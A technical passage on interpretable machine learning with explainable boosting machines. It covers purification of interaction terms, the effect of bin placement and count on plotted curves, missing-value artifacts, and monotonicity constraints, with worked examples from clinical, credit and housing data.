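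In *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework*, Hu, Nair and colleagues (2023) avoid the repeated passes by fitting an additive model of the two features to the pair term's contributions across all training cases. They then move the fitted curves from the pair term to the main effects. The regression estimates both curves at once, and the remaining pair term is uncorrelated with either curve.

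### How the data distribution changes the curves

The condition depends on the weights, so the same model can have different purified curves for different populations. The figures below come from applying the condition to the four-cell example, not from the paper:

| Distribution of cases | Effect of A | Pair term in (0,0) | In (0,1) and (1,0) | In (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% in each cell | 3.00 | +0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
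| 70% in (1,1), 10% in each other cell | 3.27 | +0.64 | −0.64 | +0.09 |
| 70% in (0,0), 10% in each other cell | 2.73 | +0.09 | −0.64 | +0.64 |

The predictions are 0, 2, 2 and 6 in every row. Raising A from 0 to 1 adds 2 when B is 0 and 4 when B is 1, and the main effect of A falls between those two values. Two hospitals could use the same model and get different purified curves because their patients differ.

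The compromise differs from the average effect of changing A. In the second row, 80% of cases have B = 1, so the average effect would be 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.6, not 3.27. The two differ because A and B are correlated. The purified main effects are the best additive summary of the model for that population, which gives more weight to values of B at which A varies more. An analyst who wants the average effect of changing a feature has to calculate it from the predictions.

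Correlation can also give a feature a curved main effect when the feature affects the outcome only through an interaction. Suppose two normally distributed features have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and the outcome is their product. Purification then gives each feature a U-shaped curve, $0.4(x^2 - 1)$, and leaves only 36% of the product's variance in the pair term. Hu and colleagues saw this in simulations with correlated features, where all three algorithms they compared produced roughly quadratic curves for features in interactions. They warn that the functional ANOVA may not reproduce the formula that generated the data.

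Lengerich and colleagues consider the true distribution of the features to be the correct set of weights, but analysts rarely know it. The paper compares three estimates:

- Uniform weights count every cell equally.
- Empirical weights use the number of training cases in each cell.
- Laplace weights add the uniform and empirical weights, so that every cell counts for something.

Uniform weights make the main effects depend on combinations that may be impossible, such as a newborn who weighs 90 kg. The model's values in those cells are guesses, but they count as much as the values in cells with thousands of cases. Empirical weights avoid this and suit a reader who wants to know how the model behaves on people like those in the data.

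Empirical weights create a different problem, because they can give the strongest colours to cells with few cases. In a table with four cells, the size of the pure interaction in each cell is inversely proportional to the cell's weight. In the second row of the table above, its size is 0.09 in the cell with 70% of the cases and 0.64 in each of the others. If (0,1) has no cases and the other three cells are equally common, the purified model has an effect of 2 for A and an effect of 4 for B. The pair term is then zero wherever there are data, and the whole interaction of −2 appears in the empty cell.

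With the 24,508 intensive-care records of Chang and colleagues, a heatmap of 4,096 cells would average only six patients per cell, and many cells would be empty because patients cluster around typical values. Showing the number of cases beside each heatmap would help readers spot strong colours based on little data. It also helps to purify the model with both empirical and Laplace weights and compare the resulting curves, since any part that differs depends heavily on sparse cells.

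### What purification changed in fitted models

Lengerich and colleagues tested purification on GA2Ms from InterpretML and on XGBoost models whose trees could make at most two successive splits. These XGBoost models also consist of main effects and pair terms, but their fitting doesn't favour main effects, so more of the main effects can end up in the pair terms than in a GA2M.

An XGBoost model predicted California house prices from 1990 census data. Before purification, its heatmap for latitude and longitude put the most expensive homes in the Pacific Ocean. Lengerich and colleagues trace this to the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco. The heatmap probably had high values along the latitude of Los Angeles and the longitude of San Francisco, which cross far out at sea. Purification moved these single-feature effects into the separate curves for latitude and longitude, and the high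 values over the ocean disappeared from the heatmap. The predictions stayed the same, so the model would still give a high price for a house at that spot.

Lengerich and colleagues used the COMPAS data to train some models to predict reoffending and others to imitate the COMPAS risk score. Many main effects that XGBoost learned directly had the opposite sign to those in GAMs, purified GA2Ms and the purified XGBoost model. An auditor who read the unpurified terms could therefore conclude that a characteristic lowers the score when it raises the score in the other models. The choice of weights also changed the strength of the main effects considerably. The paper is inconsistent about whether this choice changed any signs, with occasional changes reported in one passage and none in another.

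The third dataset, MIMIC-III, contains records of intensive-care patients, and the models predicted death in hospital. Purification did not visibly change the GA2M's age curve, but it noticeably changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that appeared in many pair terms. The shape of this curve near a value of 50 also depended on the weights.

Some purified curves in these experiments were rougher than the originals. Purification adds nothing to the model, so the roughness must already have been in the pair terms, where a reader of the curves couldn't see it. A smooth curve in an unpurified model may therefore give a false impression of stability. Lengerich and colleagues suspect that tree-based models fit too much noise in their pair terms. In preliminary tests, they could often simplify the main effects, sometimes with a small gain in accuracy.

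These experiments show that purification can change a reader's conclusions, but not how often, because the paper presents only selected curves and no overall measure of the changes. It also states that purification improves the main effects of GA2Ms on average, but does not report how the improvement was measured.

Purification can change the interpretation of simulation studies too. Wright, Ziegler and König had simulated the effects of pairs of genetic variants and drawn the pessimistic conclusion that random forests are poor at learning interactions. Lengerich and colleagues purified the formulas behind the simulated data, using uniform weights:

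| Name of the simulated pattern | Main effects in the formula | Pure main effects | Product term in the formula | Pure interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction only | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Modifier | 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| No interaction | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Redundant | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | −1 | −0.25 |
| Synergistic | 1 and 1 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

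The "interaction only" pattern also has main effects. The pure interaction is equally strong in every pattern that has one, and only the main effects differ in size. Lengerich and colleagues therefore reinterpret the results as evidence that random forests find an interaction more easily when the features involved have strong main effects.

Once main effects and interactions are separate, an analyst can calculate how much of a model the main-effect curves alone show. *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov-Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions* applies the functional ANOVA to MJBoost models for 35 real regression tasks. In the median task, main effects accounted for 95% of the variance of the predictions, pairs for 5.7% and higher-order terms for 0.8%. These shares can add up to more than 100% when features are correlated, because the parts are then correlated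 too. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) finds that main effects and pairs reproduce the predictions of four kinds of model with an R² above 0.8 on every dataset it tests.

Terms that explain a small share of the variance can still be important. Removing the higher-order terms from MJBoost raised its error by a median of 4.1%, but made the error about 21 times as large on one task, predicting the frame rates of video games.

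### What two-stage fitting leaves behind

Fitting the main effects first helps keep them out of the pair terms, and for numerical outcomes it does much of what purification would do. In the four-cell example, the residuals of ±0.5 left after this stage already average zero in every slice, so a pair term that fits them is already pure.

But if the first stage stops too early, the pair term can absorb part of a main effect. If early stopping leaves A's effect at ±1.31 instead of ±1.5, the remaining ±0.19 stays in the residuals. A pair term that fits the residuals perfectly gives correct predictions, but A's curve remains too flat until purification restores it to ±1.5.

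With yes-or-no outcomes, the two stages don't produce pure terms even if both run to completion. In an invented example, the four combinations of two binary features, A and B, are equally common, and the risk of death is 90% when both are 1 and 10% otherwise. The first stage fits main effects that reproduce the average risk in each group, which gives A an effect of 2.93 on the log-odds. In the finished model, raising A from 0 to 1 changes the log-odds by 0 when B is 0 and by 4.39 when B is 1. A's pure main effect is the average of these, 2.20, so the pair term contains the difference of −0.73. The first-stage and pure effects differ because fitting balances errors in probability, whereas purification balances contributions to the log-odds.

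Hu and colleagues at Wells Fargo found a similar pattern in practice. Differences in how the algorithms divided main effects from interactions were small for numerical outcomes but could be larger for yes-or-no ones. Their main example used a million home loan records to predict serious trouble, such as bankruptcy or payments at least 180 days late. They compared an EBM with GAMI-Lin-T, their own tree-based model, which purifies its terms after fitting. The two were almost equally accurate, with AUCs of 0.853 and 0.856.

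One feature, the horizon, was the time between the latest information about a loan and the date of the prediction. Its main effect ranked seventh in GAMI-Lin-T but was not in the EBM's top ten. The EBM's curve for the horizon was also flatter. In the EBM's pair term for the horizon and early delinquency, the effect of the horizon rose even for loans with no early delinquency, while in GAMI-Lin-T's it was almost flat for those loans. Hu and colleagues conclude that the EBM's pair term had kept part of the main effect. The two models also differ in how they fit trees and select pairs, so purifying the EBM itself would have been a cleaner test.

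Purification doesn't correct every error from two-stage fitting, because it moves effects only between a pair term and the curves of its two features. In the earlier example, where the outcome was A times B and C only resembled that product, two-stage fitting gave C a false effect of ±0.80. The pair term for A and B already averages zero in every slice, so purification leaves the model unchanged, including C's curve. Purification would help only if a pair term containing C had learned a correction, which would then move into C's curve.

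### Purifying a model from InterpretML

Published descriptions disagree about whether InterpretML purifies EBMs automatically. Hu and colleagues state that EBMs do not include this step. Bosschieter and colleagues state that a purification process during training keeps each feature's effect out of its pair terms. Their paper shares an author, Rich Caruana, with the paper on purification.

The software's documentation fits the first account better. InterpretML lists no purification setting for its regression model, and its *purify* page documents a separate function that an analyst can apply to a table of scores. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of interpret*, a copy of the release notes, the developers moved this function from a research folder to the library's general tools in June 2024. The notes up to July 2025 don't mention adding it to the default fitting. Lengerich's research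 group also offers purification as an add-on, with a demonstration in the toolkit described in Ecosyste.ms' *EBM Utils*.

The word "pure" in InterpretML's documentation can mislead readers. An example of custom interactions builds a "pure pair model" on top of the main effects, but "pure" there means only that the second model contains just pair terms, and the example never calls the purification function.

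An analyst can test whether the pair terms in any fitted EBM are pure. The attribute term_scores_ contains each heatmap's values, and bin_weights_ contains the total weight of the training cases in each cell. When the analyst multiplies the two tables cell by cell, each row and column of the result should sum to nearly zero if the term is pure. A large sum shows that part of a main effect is still in the heatmap.

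To purify the term, the analyst passes the same two tables to the purify function. It returns a pure table and corrections for the two curves and the intercept, all of which the analyst then has to put into the model. By default, the function processes the two features in random order and continues until the result stops improving. The order matters only if the analyst sets a tolerance that makes the function stop earlier, since the first feature could then get too much of the effect.

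Heatmaps usually have coarser bins than curves, so the corrections have fewer steps than the curves they apply to. If a curve's bin spans a boundary between two heatmap bins, the analyst has to split the curve's bin to keep every prediction unchanged.

The error bars need updating as well. Lengerich and colleagues show that purifying the average of several tables gives the same result as averaging the purified tables. An analyst can therefore purify the tables from each outer bag with the same weights and recalculate the spread at each point, so that the grey error band matches the new curve.

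## How the number and placement of bins change a curve

All the values in a bin share one entry in an EBM's lookup table, so the curve can change height only at the cuts between bins. Suppose the risk score really drops by 0.4 at a systolic blood pressure of 200, but one bin runs from 195 to 205. If half of the bin's patients are on each side of 200, its value falls about halfway between the two levels, and the plot shows two drops of about 0.2, at 195 and 205.

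The spacing of the data also limits how precisely a step can be located. In the toy dataset with values 7.0, 8.0 and 9.0, InterpretML put the cuts at 7.5 and 8.5, but any other cuts between neighbouring values would have separated them equally well. A step at 7.5 shows that the model treats 7 and 8 differently, but it isn't evidence of a threshold at 7.5 in particular.

### Where the cuts go

By default, InterpretML places the cuts so that each bin holds about the same number of cases. An analyst can choose a different rule for each feature:

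| Setting | Rule | Effect on a long tail | Effect on familiar thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| quantile (default) | Equal numbers of cases per bin | Fine steps for most cases, one wide step for the tail | Cuts fall at odd values such as 49,870 |
| rounded_quantile | As above, with cuts rounded where possible | Nearly the same | Cuts often fall on round numbers |
| uniform | Equal widths | Most cases share a few bins, and the rest are nearly empty | Cuts depend on the lowest and highest values |
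| winsorized | Quantiles set the two outermost cuts, with equal widths between them | The tail goes into the end bins | Cuts rarely match a threshold |
| a list of numbers | The analyst sets every cut | The analyst decides | Cuts match the chosen thresholds exactly |

In a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 people, the highest income is 5 million and nearly everyone earns less than 150,000. With 64 equal-width bins, each bin spans about 78,000, so nearly everyone falls into the first two and the plot shows almost nothing about ordinary incomes. Equal-frequency bins hold about 156 people each, so the curve has fine steps across ordinary incomes. But the top bin might run from 300,000 to 5 million, and a reader could mistake its long flat line for evidence that income stops mattering above 300,000.

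Hand-set cuts suit features with official thresholds, but the analyst has to check which side of the cut the threshold belongs on. A value equal to a cut goes into the upper bin, so a cut at 200 groups patients at exactly 200 with those above it. That fits a rule of "200 or more" but not "above 200". Hand-set cuts also limit where the curve can change. If the analyst allows cuts only at 140 and 180, any change in risk has to appear at one of them, so a step at 180 is not evidence that risk changes exactly there.

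### How many bins

By default, InterpretML uses at most 1,024 bins for a feature's curve and 64 per feature for a heatmap. A feature with few distinct values gets fewer, so age in whole years from 18 to 90 can't have more than 73. According to InterpretML, going above 1,024 changes accuracy very little, except perhaps on very large datasets. For heatmaps, going above 64 makes fitting much slower for very little benefit, although 256 or more might help slightly. This advice covers accuracy, memory and fitting time, but not how easy the plots are to read.

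An analyst who fits curves and pair terms together instead of in two stages currently has to use the same bin limit for both, so either the curves lose detail or the heatmaps become very large.

Published defaults for the number of bins also differ. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) lists a default of 32 bins per feature for pair terms, probably from an earlier release. A heatmap with 32 bins per feature has a quarter as many cells as one with 64.

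Fang and colleagues got good results from their modified algorithm with 64 or 255 bins. They also got good results when the number of bins was close to the cube root of the number of cases, which matches the assumptions behind their confidence intervals. The cube root is about 22 for 10,000 cases and 100 for a million, far below InterpretML's limit of 1,024 bins.

### How little data one bin contains

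Suppose a dataset has 10,000 patients, of whom 10% died. If an analyst estimated the death rate in each bin from that bin's n patients alone, the standard error would be $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9 / n}$:

| Division | Patients in each part | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 22 bins | 455 | 1.4 |
| 64 bins | 156 | 2.4 |
| 1,024 bins | 10 | 9.5 |
| Heatmap of 64 by 64 (4,096 cells) | 2.4 | 19 |

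With 1,024 bins, the standard error of a bin's death rate is nearly as large as the rate. Even if every bin had the same true risk, 35% of the ten-patient bins would by chance contain no deaths, and 7% would have an observed death rate of 30% or more. In the heatmap, more than three-quarters of the cells would contain no deaths.

An EBM's curve is much steadier than this because the program does not estimate each bin separately. A two-leaf tree makes one cut and averages over all the patients on each side. Suppose a ten-patient bin in the middle of the range has three deaths where the model predicts one, and the other patients show no pattern. Separating this bin from all the others would reduce the squared error by 0.4, but that takes two cuts. A single cut beside the bin reduces the error by only 0.0004. A pattern that spans many bins produces a much larger reduction, so the program fits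 it first, and early stopping can end the fitting before the trees pick up much of the noise in single bins.

One cut can isolate a bin at either end of the range, so if the same three deaths fell in an end bin, that cut would reduce the error by the full 0.4. The ends of a curve are therefore especially sensitive to noise. The default minimum leaf size of 4 patients gives little protection, because each bin in this example holds more patients than that. Raising the minimum to 20, the highest value that InterpretML suggests trying, would force the end leaf to cover at least two bins.

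The other safeguards are the smoothing rounds, which start the curve from random cuts, and the averaging over outer bags. Trees with three leaves weaken the protection because they can isolate a bin anywhere. InterpretML's guidance is to use three leaves for features with many sharp changes and two for smooth ones.

Chang and colleagues tested a model without such pooling. It divided each feature into at most 255 bins and fitted a separate weight for each bin, ignoring which bins were neighbours. On the MIMIC-II intensive-care data, its AUC was 0.811, compared with 0.834 for the EBM. In simulations based on those data, its worst-case fidelity was 6.6 out of 100, compared with 61.2 for the EBM. An EBM's curve stays steady mainly because of how the trees combine the bins, so a limit of 1,024 bins is less risky than the table suggests.

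### The bin for missing values

A missing value has no natural place on a feature's axis, so InterpretML stores a separate score for it. An analyst can choose how the trees handle this bin during fitting:

- "Separate", the default, gives missing values their own leaf in every tree. This can overfit, especially if few values are missing.
- "Low" and "high" put the bin at the left or right end of the range. The missing cases can then affect the scores of the neighbouring bins, and the other way round.
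- "Gain" puts the missing cases into whichever leaf reduces the error most at each step.

InterpretML does not yet offer advice on choosing between them.

Many analysts instead fill the gaps before fitting, often with the average. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) traces the sudden drop in the intensive-care curve for the P/F ratio, which measures how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood, to this practice. Doctors don't measure the ratio if a patient's fingertip quickly regains its colour after being pinched, so 60% of patients had no value. Someone had entered the average of the other patients' values, 323.6 (Chang and colleagues give 332), for all the healthy patients.

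No cut can separate identical values, so patients whose missing ratios were filled in share a bin with anyone whose measured ratio is about 323. The patients with measured ratios have impaired lungs, but the model gives them the low risk of the healthy majority in the bin. Redrawing the curve can't correct this, because a single point on it sets the risk for both groups. Coarser bins would hide the sharp drop but make the error worse, since more patients with impaired lungs would share the bin. Chen and colleagues recommend marking missing values with a unique code.

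More sophisticated ways of filling in missing values did no better. MissForest predicts each missing value with a random forest, and another method averages the values of the most similar patients. Both gave the unmeasured patients ratios well below 1,000, although their true ratios were probably around that healthy level. This lowered the predicted risk for ratios from 0 to 800 without creating an obvious spike, so a reader could easily miss the error. For urea, a measure related to kidney function, both methods also added many small spikes to the curve.

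Chen and colleagues propose an automatic check for missing values that have been replaced with a feature's average. It measures how sharply the curve bends at each bin, flags the most extreme 5% of bins, and reports a problem if one of them contains the feature's average. It reported problems for 4 of 13 continuous features, including one with a spike too small to notice by eye. If the flags fell at random, we would expect it to report a problem for fewer than one of the 13.

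A curve can still mislead when missing values have a unique code. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had no recorded heart rate and were coded as zero. Staff had left out normal rates, so no patient had a recorded rate between 38 and 125. The curve added 0.22 to the risk score throughout this range but subtracted 0.04 for patients coded as zero. If a hospital began to record normal heart rates, the model would therefore predict higher risks for its healthier patients. Chen and colleagues lowered the curve in this range to match the score for missing values.

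The score for missing values can also help show whether values are missing completely at random, meaning that every patient is equally likely to lack the value. If they are, patients without the value should have average risk and the score should be close to zero. Chen and colleagues turned this into a statistical test. In simulations where values were not missing completely at random, their test detected this in 89% to 91% of datasets, while a standard test detected it in all of them. The standard test is safer for detection, but the EBM also shows whether patients with missing values have higher or lower risk than average.

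### Jumps that reflect real events

The drop in the P/F curve reflects a fault in the data that fine steps exposed. Chang and colleagues found it with both FLAM and the EBM. Only the tree-based models showed the dips in the blood pressure curve near 175, 200 and 225, because FLAM's curve was too flat and the spline's too smooth. If doctors do treat patients more aggressively above these thresholds, the smoother models missed a clinically important pattern.

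Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, searched for such patterns systematically. They first simulated how treatment rules affect observed risk. If doctors strictly follow a threshold that is too high, risk rises up to the threshold and then drops abruptly. If doctors follow it loosely, risk declines gradually instead, so a smooth hump can also indicate a treatment threshold.

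They then fitted tree-based GAMs to three versions of the MIMIC intensive-care database, collected over several decades. In the latest, MIMIC-IV, the risk of death peaks at a creatinine level of 3.5 mg/dL and then falls, although higher creatinine indicates worse kidney function. Two widely used severity scores have a threshold at 3.5. Patients above this level were also more likely to receive continuous renal replacement therapy, a form of dialysis. In all three versions, risk also falls once blood sodium passes 150 mEq/L, and MIMIC-IV shows more use of water and electrolytes above that level.

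These examples are much stronger than the blood pressure dips because the treatment records are evidence from outside the mortality curve. The age curve is harder to interpret. Its jumps at 50, 55 and 60 faded in later versions of the database, while one at 80 remained. Lengerich and colleagues attribute the fading to better care, but jumps that were only noise would also disappear in new data.

Even a real jump in a risk curve does not show where treatment should begin. *Correction*, a 2014 amendment to a review of prognostic thresholds, illustrates why. If risk rises steadily, the value that best divides patients into high and low risk is usually near the middle of the group studied, but the right point for treatment depends on how well the treatment works.

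### Jumps that come from noise

Fine steps can also lead readers to explain patterns that don't exist. In Chang and colleagues' simulation with smooth true curves, the tree-based models produced a false drop at 175 as well as the false jump at 225. Treatment thresholds may still explain the dips in the real data, but the dips alone are weak evidence for them.

Such explanations are especially tempting when a dip falls near a round number. One in five whole-number blood pressures is within 2 of a multiple of 25, so a randomly placed dip has a 20% chance of appearing to match one. A reader who checks 17 curves for such matches will probably find some.

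Several checks help to separate noise from real jumps:

1. Count the cases on each side of the jump. If the analyst has not weighted the cases, bin_weights_ gives these counts.
2. Compare the jump with the error bars, stored in standard_deviations_. A jump smaller than the error bars deserves no explanation. A larger one may still be noise, because the bags share most of their cases.
3. Refit the model with other cuts, such as half as many bins or equal widths. All the outer bags use the same cuts, so the error bars can't show how much the curve depends on them. A real jump at 200 should stay close to 200, while one that depends on the binning will move or disappear.
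4. Generate artificial outcomes from a smooth model and refit the EBM, as Chang and colleagues did. If the jump comes back, the original is not good evidence of a threshold.
5. Test whether the jump predicts outcomes better than a straight line through the same region. Lengerich and colleagues use this comparison to find jumps automatically. It is more convincing with cases that the model has not seen, because the fitting has already adapted the curve to its own data.

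A jump can pass these checks and still be misleading. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2026) uses an EBM to model where the ground slid sideways in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. Shallow groundwater makes such sliding more likely, but the EBM's curve showed a lower risk where the water was less than 0.7 metres deep. Only 21 training sites had groundwater that shallow, and the ground had moved at 2 of them (about 10%), compared with 42% of all sites in the dataset.

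Although 21 is a small number, chance would produce so few cases only about once in 700 samples if the sites were independent. They probably aren't independent, because neighbouring sites tend to share the same ground. Hsiao and colleagues suspect that a feature missing from the model, such as soil type, protected these sites. Error bars and new cuts can't reveal a missing feature. The researchers noticed the problem because they knew the physics, and the bin counts showed how few sites the pattern was based on.

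### Making curves easier to read

An analyst can simplify a curve by using fewer bins, adding smoothing rounds or setting reg_alpha, a penalty used in InterpretML's smoothing demonstration. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* describes other additive models that penalise the number of steps directly. In these models, neighbouring bins share a value unless separating them improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty for another step. This can preserve a large jump while removing many small ones.

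Averaging neighbouring steps after fitting is less selective. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) describes an additive model built from two-leaf trees that smooths each curve in three passes. Each pass replaces a step's height with 60% of its own value plus 20% of each neighbour's. If the noise in neighbouring steps is independent and equally large, three passes halve it. But they shrink a drop only one step wide, like the one in the P/F curve, even more, to 36% of its depth.

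The plot remains exact if the model also predicts with the smoothed curve, but not if it only displays that curve. A later version of the same model treats a curve as a straight line when the line fits it with an R² above 0.70, which could leave out almost 30% of the curve's variation. Another model in *Agentic-imodels* displays a linear equation while a hidden EBM captures a threshold that the equation doesn't show.

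How much a simpler curve helps depends on which visual properties make a plot hard to read. The most direct evidence comes from a study of mental effort by Kruschel and colleagues. They generated 1,120 plots by fitting three types of GAM to 20 real datasets, then chose 144 that covered a wide range of shapes. Of the 83 people they recruited online, 26 failed the reading test. The other 57 each ranked 16 plots, chose the harder plot in eight pairs and rated 32 plots from 1 to 9. At least 12 people rated each plot.

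The researchers compared five measures of a plot's complexity. The table shows how much of the variance in the average ratings each one explained, before and after taking its logarithm:

| Measure | Original | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinks (local peaks and troughs) | 73.2% | 86.4% |
| Visual chunks (sections between changes of trend) | 69.1% | 85.7% |
| Polynomial degree needed to approximate the curve | 57.5% | 73.5% |
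| Length of the line | 61.2% | 69.4% |
| Average distance between kinks | 48.4% | 69.5% |

The number of kinks is only a slightly better predictor than the number of visual chunks when both are on a logarithmic scale. In the paired comparisons, the kink count matched participants' choices 75.4% of the time, contradicted them 15.6% of the time, and was tied in the remaining 9%. Line length never tied and matched their choices 78.3% of the time. The evidence that reversals make a plot harder to read is therefore stronger than the evidence for counting them this way. In a preliminary analysis, more participants misread values on plots with higher predicted effort, so the ratings reflect more than taste.

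The formula for the predicted rating is

$$\text{effort} = 1.724 + 1.377\,\ln(1 + \text{number of kinks})$$

Halving the number of kinks in a jagged plot lowers the rating by only about one point, so light smoothing may not help much. The formula also gives a rough idea of how much harder noise makes a curve to read. If bin heights were pure noise, about two-thirds of the bins would be peaks or troughs. A curve with 8 bins would have about 4 kinks and a predicted rating of 3.9, and one with 64 bins would have about 41 kinks and a rating of 6.9. With 1,024 bins, the predicted rating would exceed the top of the scale. Real EBM curves are much steadier, but the calculation shows why a high limit on bins is risky for a feature with little effect.

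The formula counts any reversal in direction as a kink, however small, and ignores steps that continue in the same direction. A stepped curve that only rises therefore has no kinks, whether it has 8 steps or 1,000, and gets the lowest possible rating, 1.7.

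## How monotonicity constraints change a model and its plots

A stepped curve that only rises is the easiest kind to read, but lenders usually want one for another reason. In the United States, they must tell applicants why they were rejected. If predicted risk rises with debt over the whole range, "your total debt is too high" is a reason an applicant can understand and act on. If the curve for debt were U-shaped, a lender might have to tell one applicant that their debt is too high and another that theirs is too low.

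*Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) describes boosted trees with monotonicity constraints as increasingly standard in credit modelling, although traditional scorecards still dominate much of regulated lending. In medicine, analysts use constraints to stop a model from predicting that sicker patients will do better.

### Monotone terms and monotone models

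A term is monotone if its own plot never reverses direction. A model is monotone in a feature if its prediction never reverses as that feature rises with all others fixed. Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, call the second property individual monotonicity. For a rising relationship, they define it as

$$f(x_j, x_{\text{rest}}) \le f(x_j', x_{\text{rest}}) \quad \text{whenever } x_j \le x_j'$$

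for every combination of the other features. In a GAM without pair terms, the two properties coincide, because changing one feature moves the prediction along only one curve.

When a model includes pair terms, a monotone curve for one feature doesn't guarantee that the prediction is monotone in that feature. For example, if the debt curve only rises but debt also shares a heatmap with income, more debt could lower the predicted risk at some incomes. A lender needs the whole model to be monotone because applicants receive its prediction.

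A model can also be monotone when one of its terms is not. One example is the function $x_3 + x_4 + x_3x_4$, where both features lie between −1 and 1. Its slope is $1 + x_4$ in $x_3$ and $1 + x_3$ in $x_4$. Both slopes are always positive, so the function rises in both features. If the features are independent and average zero, the pure interaction is $x_3x_4$, which falls as $x_3$ rises whenever $x_4$ is negative. The main effect of $x_3$ is steep enough to outweigh this fall.

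If every cell contains some data, a pure pair term can be monotone only if it is zero everywhere. Suppose a pure pair term never falls as $x_3$ rises. Each slice with a fixed $x_4$ averages zero, so its first cell, at the lowest $x_3$, must be zero or negative. These first cells also average zero across $x_4$, so they must all be zero. A slice that starts at zero, never falls and averages zero contains only zeros. Requiring every purified heatmap to be monotone would therefore rule out interactions.

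An analyst can check a fitted EBM for monotonicity directly from its tables. For each step from one bin of feature $j$ to the next, the model never falls if

$$\Delta f_j + \sum_k \min_{x_k} \Delta f_{jk}(x_k) \ge 0$$

where Δ is the change across the step and the sum covers every feature $k$ that shares a heatmap with $j$. Suppose the age curve rises by 0.30 at one step. The same step changes the heatmap with blood pressure by between −0.10 and +0.15, and the heatmap with heart rate by between −0.25 and +0.20. Either heatmap alone would leave a rise, but the worst combination gives 0.30 − 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.05, so the model is not monotone in age. This check is exact when no term involves three or more features. It may flag a combination that no real patient has.

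### Constraints during fitting

The first way to make an EBM's curve monotone is to constrain the fitting. The analyst sets each feature's constraint to +1 (only rising), −1 (only falling) or 0 (no constraint). Other boosting libraries offer the same option and enforce it by rejecting any split that would make the curve step in the wrong direction. If every tree only steps upwards, their sum also only steps upwards.

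Garve, in *Monotone models*, a discussion on GitHub, asked InterpretML's developers for this option. Rich Caruana, one of the developers, replied that boosting gets around such constraints when features are correlated. He gave the example of a dataset with two copies of a feature, only one of which has a constraint. The numbers below are invented to illustrate it:

| Level of the feature | Pattern in the data | Constrained copy | Unconstrained copy | Sum of the two |
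|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| High | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

The constrained copy's curve never falls, but predictions for real people still fall from the middle level to the high one, because the two copies always change together. The constraint only moves the fall to a different plot. The model still meets the formal definition of monotonicity in the constrained copy, because that definition holds the other copy fixed.

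For this reason, InterpretML's documentation recommends that analysts correct the curve after fitting instead. Several users in the discussion disagreed. Garve argued that a later correction only alters what the model has learned, and that correlated features cause trouble in any case, so users should deal with them separately. Caruana agreed that constraints during fitting are best for a user who needs every feature to be monotone. The developers eventually added an option to constrain the fit, but they recommend it only for investigation or when the analyst is certain that the underlying process is monotone, as in some physical systems.

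Correcting afterwards does not fully solve the problem of correlated features either. Without constraints, an EBM would give each copy about half the effect, or 0, 0.5 and 0.2. If the three levels are equally common, correcting one copy changes its curve to 0, 0.35 and 0.35. The sum is 0, 0.85 and 0.55, so the prediction still falls by 0.30 instead of 0.60. The advantage is that the other copy's plot still shows the same dip, so an analyst can find and correct it too.

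### Correcting a finished curve

InterpretML's monotonize function corrects a curve by isotonic regression, which finds the closest curve that never reverses. If $f_b$ is the original score in bin $b$ and $w_b$ is the number of training cases there, a rising correction $g$ minimises

$$\sum_b w_b\,(g_b - f_b)^2 \quad \text{subject to } g_1 \le g_2 \le g_3 \le \dots$$

The usual algorithm, pool adjacent violators, moves along the bins from left to right. When a score is lower than the one before it, the algorithm merges the two bins and replaces both scores with their weighted average. If this average is lower than the score of the preceding bin, it merges that bin too.

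| Bin | Cases | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 300 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only bins 2 and 3 are in the wrong order. Their weighted average is (100 × 0.4 + 300 × 0.2)/400 = 0.25, which is closer to bin 3's score because bin 3 has more cases. The average score over all 600 cases stays at 0.27.

If the true curve never falls, this correction can't move the plot further from it, measured by the same weighted squared distance. That is a strong argument for isotonic regression, but only when the analyst is right about the direction. Suppose a U-shaped curve has scores of 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.6 in five equally large bins. Forcing it to rise gives 0.25 in the first four bins and 0.6 in the last, so most of the extra risk at the low end disappears. By default, monotonize chooses the direction from a rank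 correlation, even for a U-shaped curve. It is safer to look at the curve first and set the direction by hand.

*Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (Nori, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) describes a case where the correction is easy to justify. The researchers trained EBMs with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that a published model reveals little about any one person. With a lot of noise, the model's age curve showed a considerably lower risk of death at 80 than at 77 or 82. The same model trained without noise had no such dip, so the researchers knew the noise had caused it. They removed the dip with isotonic regression, which revealed nothing more about the patients because it used only the noisy curve and the published bin counts. With ordinary data, an analyst has no noise-free model to check a dip against.

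The monotonize function changes one feature's curve but none of the heatmaps. InterpretML therefore advises analysts to exclude every pair term that contains a feature if the whole model has to be monotone in it. This is safe but rules out many interactions. With 20 features, for example, an analyst who needs monotonicity in seven of them can keep only pairs of the other 13, which make up 78 of the 190 possible pairs.

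### Building a monotone model with pair terms

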